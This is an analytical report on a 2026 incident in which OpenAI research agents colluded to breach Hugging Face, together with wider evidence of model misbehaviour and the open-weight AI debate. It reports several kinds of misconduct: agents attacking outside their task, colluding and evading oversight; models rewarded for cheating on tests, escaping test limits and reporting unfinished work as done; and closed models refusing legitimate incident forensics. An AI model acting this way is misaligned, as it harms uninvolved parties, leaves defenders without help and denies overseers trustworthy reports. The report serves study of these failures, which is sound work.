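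A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that thought about telling a human what was going on, but none of them did.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that were in contact with the others as the attack began to spread, more than 90% joined. An average over all runs would have hidden how common this behaviour was among agents that had the opportunity.

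The research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the attacking agents ran on it, which seems to be the opposite of what the commercial argument predicts. The 95% figure can't establish this alone, because it also depends on how many agents ran on each model. Still, agents running on both models attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading commercial product and the research model was more capable, this is enough to refute the simple version of the premise.

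Barak holds that present misalignment is "bounded", meaning that a model's failures stay related to its task. The agents' motives in the breach fit this description fairly well. But Barak also hoped that developers could use one model to monitor another without fearing that the two would conspire. Hundreds of agents instead helped one another break the rules, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training its models to work in teams.

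The investigators faced the same difficulty, because they had too much material to read and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so their account may be too kind to the agents. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though the investigators say that any important removals are disclosed in the report.

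Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, takes a more favourable view of the models. He thinks they "do generally seem aligned", because they shared resources and helped each other as good colleagues would, and he puts more of the blame on companies that do not watch their models closely enough. He is right that nothing in the record suggests malice or a long-term plan. But the agents helped each other at the expense of the people who had instructed them, and customers who pay for an aligned model want it to put their interests ahead of those of other agents.

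### What training and customers reward

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that both this kind of cheating and attempts to get around the limits of the test environment had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

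The longer an agent was allowed to work on a task, the more likely it was to join the others. Customers value persistence because a model that gives up early is no use for a long job. Giving up early was also one of the faults that made gpt-oss a poor hacker. Lambert says Claude feels much less dangerous than OpenAI's models simply because it is sometimes a bit lazy. If he is right, customers who pay for more persistent models are also paying for a trait that made the breach more likely.

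There was evidence of milder misconduct in commercial models before the breach. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped before finishing a large job and reported that it was done. One model ran a script to set up new computers, saw that it had failed, and did not mention this. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task where answers could not be checked automatically. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer.

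According to the essay, the models learn to make their work look good because training rewards work that looks good to whoever grades it. The essay does not accuse them of sabotage or of secretly pursuing a goal. It draws on unusual experience, mostly of leaving agents alone for long periods with tasks near the limit of their ability. Somebody who works closely with a model on ordinary programming would see much less of this behavior.

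The Redwood essay expects the market to fix part of the problem. It gives a 70% chance that these faults will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. It is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will do the same for work that even experts find hard to judge, in which it includes much of AI safety research. If so, the market could produce models that are reliable at writing software but much less reliable at helping with safety research.

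### Signs of improvement

After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began monitoring the written reasoning of models in training and testing. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they get a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

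It also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. Heavy use could still produce many attacks. If one run in 30 had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would leave more than 300 failures in every million runs.

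The improvement came from system-level safeguards, so it is evidence that OpenAI's products are safer than its bare models, but weaker evidence that the models are aligned. OpenAI runs bare models in its own research, and anyone who stole the weights would also have a bare model. OpenAI says it is also changing its training to reward honesty and discourage cheating. Those changes would alter the weights themselves, but its August report gives no results for them.

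Over the same period, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists disclosures such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that included training directly on misaligned behaviour.

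Anthropic had also reported progress, describing Mythos Preview in its documentation as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". Redwood Research's essay, relying only on public evidence, guessed that the model behaved somewhat better than its predecessors but was not a huge improvement. A company can raise its scores on the tests it has without improving a model's conduct elsewhere, and the essay said Anthropic's tests probably covered long, unsupervised work on very hard tasks less well.

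According to the essay, when Mythos Preview was given impossible tasks and clear instructions not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much as earlier models had. Impossible tasks also led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out. A model can therefore behave better on average and still misbehave in the kind of situation that led to the breach.

### A defender with the weaker model

When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first turned to leading closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". The staff had to paste in the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out.

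Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the reconstruction in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

The defender used GLM-5.2, an open model that the UK AI Security Institute found to be about level on hacking tasks with closed models four to seven months older. The attack used the most capable closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one, with their filters off.

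A defender needs a model that completes as much of the work as possible, so a closed model needs a large lead in ability to make up for even a moderate rate of refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed model refuses half the steps in an investigation and succeeds at 90% of the rest. It completes 45% of the work. An open model that refuses none of the steps and succeeds at only 70% of them completes 70%. At these success rates, the open model completes more of the work if the closed one refuses more than about 22% of the steps.

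This attack was unusual because the attacker's models belonged to OpenAI, the company that made them. Ordinary criminals can't switch off OpenAI's filters, but they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A defender whose closed model refuses to help then has no advantage over them. If they jailbreak a closed model instead, they have an advantage over that defender. Hugging Face did not know at first whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and pointed out that in either case no usage policy was restraining the attacker. Safeguards that slow down criminals are still worth having, and Hugging Face said explicitly that its experience was not an argument against them.

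### Vetted access and who is left out

The obvious remedy is to check who the defenders are and give them models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are two such programmes. This approach largely solves the problem for organisations admitted in time, because they get the strongest models and criminals do not.

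OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the breach, although Hugging Face is one of the best-known companies in AI and an obvious target. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software is less likely to have applied, and neither can go through vetting during a weekend attack. Even a willing company may not be free to decide whom to admit, because governments may have a say. Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating in June 2026 how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

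Even after vetting, a victim has to trust the provider, because it must send its logs, including any stolen passwords, to another company's servers. If that provider had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would have been using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which the same model had taken part. The METR and Redwood investigators had to accept that risk, which a defender can avoid by running its own copy of a different model.

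Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. Hugging Face has its own AI servers, so this is easier for it than for most of its readers. One reader asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be good enough for people without such hardware. Another answered that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. These have 128 GB of memory each, so four could hold the compressed version of the model. A small company could afford this setup, but it would also need somebody who knew how to use it.

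### Delangue and Papadatos on open defence

After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in a comment published with OpenAI's statement that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and that every defender should have access to AI. He has also claimed that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that claim overstated in The Next Web's report on the exchange. He thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt to new tools faster than most defenders.

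Both men have a stake in the question. Delangue's company depends on people sharing open models. Papadatos runs an organisation that evaluates AI risks, and it could not finish one of its own tests because Claude's safeguards led the model to refuse.

The breach supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 helped a skilled team understand an attack when better models would not. It is less clear that open models stopped the attack. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion by using language models to sort through its security alerts, but it does not say that those models were open-weight. Most of the agents, including the ones directing the attack, had stopped running by the time Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. Wijk and colleagues think that an unexpected outside process probably shut them down early on July 12. If they had kept running, the attack would have been much harder for Hugging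 Face to stop.

Papadatos's rule would not have prevented the breach, since every attacker the investigators identified ran on a closed model. It would also have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2, which the company used to read its logs. His argument is stronger for future attacks, because a ransomware gang can get the same weights and will probably use them before a hospital does.

The two positions would conflict less if closed developers admitted many more defenders to their programmes in advance and let them run the models somewhere private. Defenders would then have little need for open weights in an emergency. Until that happens, an organisation outside the programmes must choose between a stronger model that may refuse to help and a weaker one that its attacker can also download.

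## Kimi K3: why companies give capable models away

Hugging Face and any criminal could run GLM-5.2 on their own servers because Z.AI had paid to train the model and then let everyone download it. How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends largely on how many companies are willing to do this and how much they can spend. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, but within three days Moonshot had run short of computing power to serve it.

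### Release and licence

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and can read text, images and video. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size. Moonshot offered it on its own servers from October 23 and released the weights on November 4.

Anyone may download these models, but few people can run them well. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for K3. At $3 per chip per hour, that comes to $192 an hour, or about $32,000 a week. Most customers would rather pay by the token, and Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot therefore loses fewer customers by publishing the weights than one might expect. Its more serious competitors are companies that can host the same model on their own chips.

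K3's licence is aimed at those companies. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *27th July 2026* that the licence for Kimi K2 in 2025 required only that very large businesses display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven providers were already selling K3 through OpenRouter when Willison wrote, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If their agreements give Moonshot a share of the sales, Moonshot earns money from chips it does not have to buy or rent.

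K3.1 Pro has the same clause and costs a third less, at $2 and $10, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### Where K3 trails, by Moonshot's own account

Moonshot said at launch that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's published results, K3 beat Fable on three of eight coding tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools, compared with Fable's 53.3%. The results may understate Fable's performance relative to K3, because on some tests the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable refused.

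Moonshot also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" and warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. It attributed this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. As with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a quality that customers value made the model less likely to do what its user intended.

K3.1 Pro narrowed some of the gaps. ITHome reprinted results in which it scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 39.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users respond to their work, placed it first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. The ranking supports Moonshot's admission that its models are worse to use than their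 test scores suggest.

### What a company gains by publishing

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Moonshot could let other companies serve the customers it turned away and so keep them using its model, while a closed developer would lose them. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gave the same explanation for Chinese open releases, and added that foreign hosts can buy Nvidia chips that Chinese developers cannot easily get.

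Open weights also help a lesser-known company compete with closed rivals. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune figures repeated in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). K3 cost less than a third of that, and K3.1 Pro costs a fifth. A business that likes the price but doesn't want to send its data to a Chinese company can use another host.

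Amazon has a different reason to give a model away. It makes chips and rents out computers, so it can profit from a free model if people run it on Amazon's hardware. On December 1, 2026, it released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, which has 1.1 trillion weights. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) puts annual sales of Amazon's chips at more than $25 billion. If Ergo raised those sales by even 1%, it would add more than $250 million a year. Like Moonshot, Amazon requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate deal, so releasing Ergo doesn't hand the hosting business to its rivals.

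Ergo does not have to be the best model for this to work. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 46.6 for K3.1 Pro, and 65.4 on Amazon's own software test, compared with 85.3 for Opus 5.5. Its advantages are speed and price. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's servers. Amazon is also courting customers who want an American alternative to Chinese models.

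Publishing a model's weights may also help a company hire. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A company that can't match those salaries can offer researchers public credit for their work. How much releasing the weights helps is unclear, since a company that publishes only its research can offer much the same credit.

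Good public results may also impress investors. Moonshot completed a funding round in October that valued it at about $50 billion, and it hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

Governments have an interest too, though the evidence in K3's case is thin. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised the model two days after its launch. This shows that the city government was proud of the model, but not that any official asked Moonshot to publish the weights. Moonshot said it aimed to spread advanced AI and promote research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

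### Why companies stop

The cost of training is the most obvious reason to stop giving models away. Kimi K2 reportedly cost about $4.6 million to train, according to a CNBC figure repeated in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. But a developer also pays for the experiments that lead up to the final training run. Epoch AI found that experiments at two Chinese developers, Z.AI and MiniMax, used much more computing than the final runs. Costs have also risen. In November 2026, Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for access to newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. That is more than 30 times the reported cost of K2, although the chips would presumably have served more than one project.

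A developer that publishes its weights also has to share the revenue with hosting companies, which can keep everything their customers pay unless the licence says otherwise. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August 2026 one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's paid interface had handled daily at the end of March.

Legal liability could become another reason, because courts or governments may hold a developer responsible for downloaded copies it can no longer control. Amazon attaches an acceptable-use policy to Ergo, which may help the company in court.

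Meta has changed its position more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay supporting open models, partly because outside developers would help improve them. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, and by April 2026 reports said that its next generation would be closed. It then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved towards openness, releasing ERNIE 4.5 as an open model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

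These cases suggest that companies are most willing to publish when they are behind. A follower has little to lose, because customers who want the best model are already buying someone else's, while a leader would be giving away what its customers pay most for. If this pattern holds, open models will usually trail closed ones, partly because of commercial incentives. Llama 3.1 405B may have been an exception. Epoch AI's index put it level with the best closed model when Meta released it, but Cloutier and colleagues scored it at 86, behind GPT-4o at 95.5.

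### The tenfold gap in computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. A company with less computing power can't train models as large, run as many experiments or serve as many customers. Epoch considers whether such a company could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or training on the outputs of their models.

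Inventing better methods is unlikely to be enough. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing, and some of the best ideas help larger models more. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If its rivals had made no progress in the meantime, that would have reduced a tenfold disadvantage to a fourfold one. But they did improve, and because Moonshot publishes its designs, they can use its improvements too.

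Other developers can copy a new AI system quickly. When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, it released few details about how the program worked. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it. The team's version scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used about half the computing. After OpenAI showed that a model could reason step by step, several other developers released such models within months.

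Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions, and the richest companies can afford to hire the best people away from the others. Even a known method takes time to copy. If a new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Epoch therefore doubts that copying helps the smaller companies enough to offset a tenfold gap.

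### How much distillation contributes

Epoch thinks distillation helps them most. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 answers from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then scored 62.1% on the graduate-level science test GPQA, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 33.8%, so a small model can't gain all of the larger model's abilities this way.

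The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on the science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Both figures probably exaggerate the benefit for general ability, since a developer can choose training examples that suit a particular test. Epoch also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

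Epoch guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. A distilled model may do well on tests but less well on everything else. Its developer also still has to have it practise on tasks, because imitating finished answers does not teach a model everything about long jobs.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean in time. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate, a company with a gap of G to close is behind by

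12 × ln G / ln 4 months.

A tenfold gap then equals about 20 months of growth. If distillation made each unit of computing four times as useful, the gap would shrink to a factor of 2.5, or about 8 months, which is somewhat longer than the measured lag. The factor of four is only an assumption, and spending is a crude measure of progress, but the calculation illustrates how a company with a tenth of the computing could stay within a year of the leaders.

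### Allegations and replies

Closed developers say that much of this distillation breaks their rules. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the much larger figures that Anthropic published in September. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch used for the February allegations.

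| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 121 billion |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | June and July | 34 billion |

Even the smallest total is more than eight times the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. If the allegations are right, these companies had enough material to improve their models considerably. But the number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says, for example, that Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers.

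Anthropic sells a competing product and made these counts itself. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation, saying that six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI, had been systematically extracting abilities from American models since 2024. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House had earlier accused Moonshot of using Fable to create K3.

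Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This does not rule out distillation, because a developer can redesign a model and also train it on another model's answers. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's outputs could hardly have shaped the pre-training of such a large model. They could have helped in post-training, and earlier Claude models were available for longer.

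Anthropic also alleges that Z.AI tried to learn from Fable's hacking abilities, found the model's defences too strong, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 soon afterwards and called its hacking ability "emergent". If Anthropic is right, that description omits Z.AI's use of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic argued in February that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. K3's behavior in a joint British and American evaluation is consistent with that claim. It helped build exploits without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests regardless of where the rest of its training came from, so K3's missing safeguards may be due more to its developer's choices than to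 distillation.

The same evaluation suggests that distillation has limits. Forkast reports that on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. One plausible mechanism is that when a closed model refuses to build exploits, a model trained on its outputs has none to learn from.

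Developers can also train open models on the outputs of other open models. Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of Inkling's post-training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It could do this legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs this way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this practice to grow and thinks it weakens the claim that open models depend on Claude and GPT. The practice would help developers that are behind the best open model more than the developer of that model.

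### When the shortcuts close

In late 2026 Chinese developers began to lose access to both distillation and chips, which provides some evidence of how much each had mattered. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that better defences against distillation had slowed Moonshot and Z.AI (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). One of them said that Moonshot had started distilling from Google and Meta models instead. If these anonymous sources are right, distillation contributed more than Moonshot's public statements suggest.

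A new US rule also restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One source thought K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027.

If the lag grows steadily between releases, then

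average lag = lag at release + interval between releases / 2.

Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open models and each one was two months behind on release. With six months between releases, the average lag would be five months, and with 12 months between them, it would be eight. A company short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day. But other developers' models and smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would partly fill the interval. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to about nine months.

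The two restrictions affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mostly slows post-training, and therefore the smaller updates. Limits on computing slow the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Z.AI shows how a developer can get by in the meantime. It had hoped to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. Instead it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI said a new design made GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size. The company also works with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, while Moonshot depends more heavily on rented Nvidia chips abroad.

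Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most. Alibaba or ByteDance could use data from their own products or pay people to produce training data. The largest developers would then be most likely to keep up, and whether they published their best models would matter more than it does now.

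### What customers' money pays for

The second step of the commercial argument is fairly well supported. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Customers who want a capable, obedient model are paying for the computing power that keeps closed models ahead.

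But competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of each closed model on sale. Developers could prevent this by offering their best models only to selected customers, but they would lose sales and leave more defenders without access. Demand for cheap models pays for Moonshot's next release, and demand for chips and servers pays for Amazon's. By Raschka's count, Ergo trailed the best closed models by 175 days on release, about three months more than K3.1 Pro did. Amazon also does not depend on Chinese access to Nvidia chips. Slowing Moonshot might therefore add only a few months to the lag, as long as some large American company finds it profitable to publish its models.

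None of this requires anyone to pay for an unaligned model. Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro mainly for customers who write software, analyse finances and automate office work, and it removed some hacking material from the later training. K3.1 Pro still scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, up from about 32% for K3. Z.AI had reported 78.0% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Anyone could download K3.1 Pro without vetting less than five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

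## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3's launch on July 16, 2026 revived an argument in Washington about whether to limit Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published four days later, describes several earlier attempts to do so. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some key opponents of regulation had since left the government.

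In the week after the launch, the administration narrowed its complaint. It defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" for Chinese companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The threat concerned how these companies trained their models, so a developer that stopped distilling could still have published a model dangerously good at hacking.

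### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because these can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful distillation through targeted laws, without limiting the technique itself.

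The Hugging Face breach, announced eight days earlier, supports part of this. Closed models carried out the attack, and an open one helped Hugging Face investigate it. However, the signatories offer no test for when a restriction would stop being premature.

OpenAI and Google initially held back but signed the letter over the following weekend. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by August 2. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

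Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing the weights makes no difference to this danger, because a government might train the worst such model in secret. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open weights may make these risks worse, but says a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

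He asks for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he fears that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

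The same test could affect open and closed models very differently. If a closed model is too good at designing viruses, its developer can put filters around it and still sell it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same, because the filters are not part of the weights that people download. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody may publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on the most dangerous open models. Such a ban may be sensible, but it is closer to what the signatories fear than his denial suggests.

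Both sides stand to gain from their positions. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen limits on chip sales to China, according to Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Microsoft rents out computers that people use to run these models. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Open models are cheaper competitors to its own. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate that competition.

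Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies and says this was never his goal. But his chip and distillation measures would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, so they appear to have signed the letter against their own interest, though it doesn't commit them to do anything.

### What the United States decided

On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. It is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). People familiar with the framework said that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework is also not to be read as a restriction on open models after release.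 The tests therefore exclude open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, and cover only models that a company can still withdraw. A writer in Tech Policy Press, who also opposed a ban, argued against this exemption because open models pose foreseeable risks just as closed ones do.

Chinese models were a separate issue. In October the government barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. It later considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule would discourage companies from using the models but would not forbid it.

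The Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to go further. Their November 20 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

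The chairs also reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Their evidence is that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits only five months after Mythos Preview appeared. But building exploits is one kind of hacking task, and GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader hacking index. The chairs' objection to "safely" is better supported, because they estimate that removing an open model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

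Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also propose a national effort to build American open-weight models, including "lawful access" to the strongest American models for training. That sounds like distillation with permission, which could shorten the lag further. It would make American companies less dependent on China, but criminals could download the American models as easily as Chinese ones.

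The government's strongest measure, a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the rule can also apply to chips already installed. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission.

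### Chinese and European rules

China proposed export controls of its own on October 16. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, and its thresholds for models include two trillion weights, 10^26 training operations, and a global top-ten place in relevant rankings. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the weight threshold. Customers abroad could still use restricted models through websites and apps.

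AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption covers models that people can already download, but the developer of a new model might still need a licence, even if a simpler one. Chinese officials could then decide whether the world's strongest open-weight models came out at all. If they refused, the lag would depend on the best model published elsewhere. In early December that was probably Amazon Ergo, which was 175 days behind the best closed models at release.

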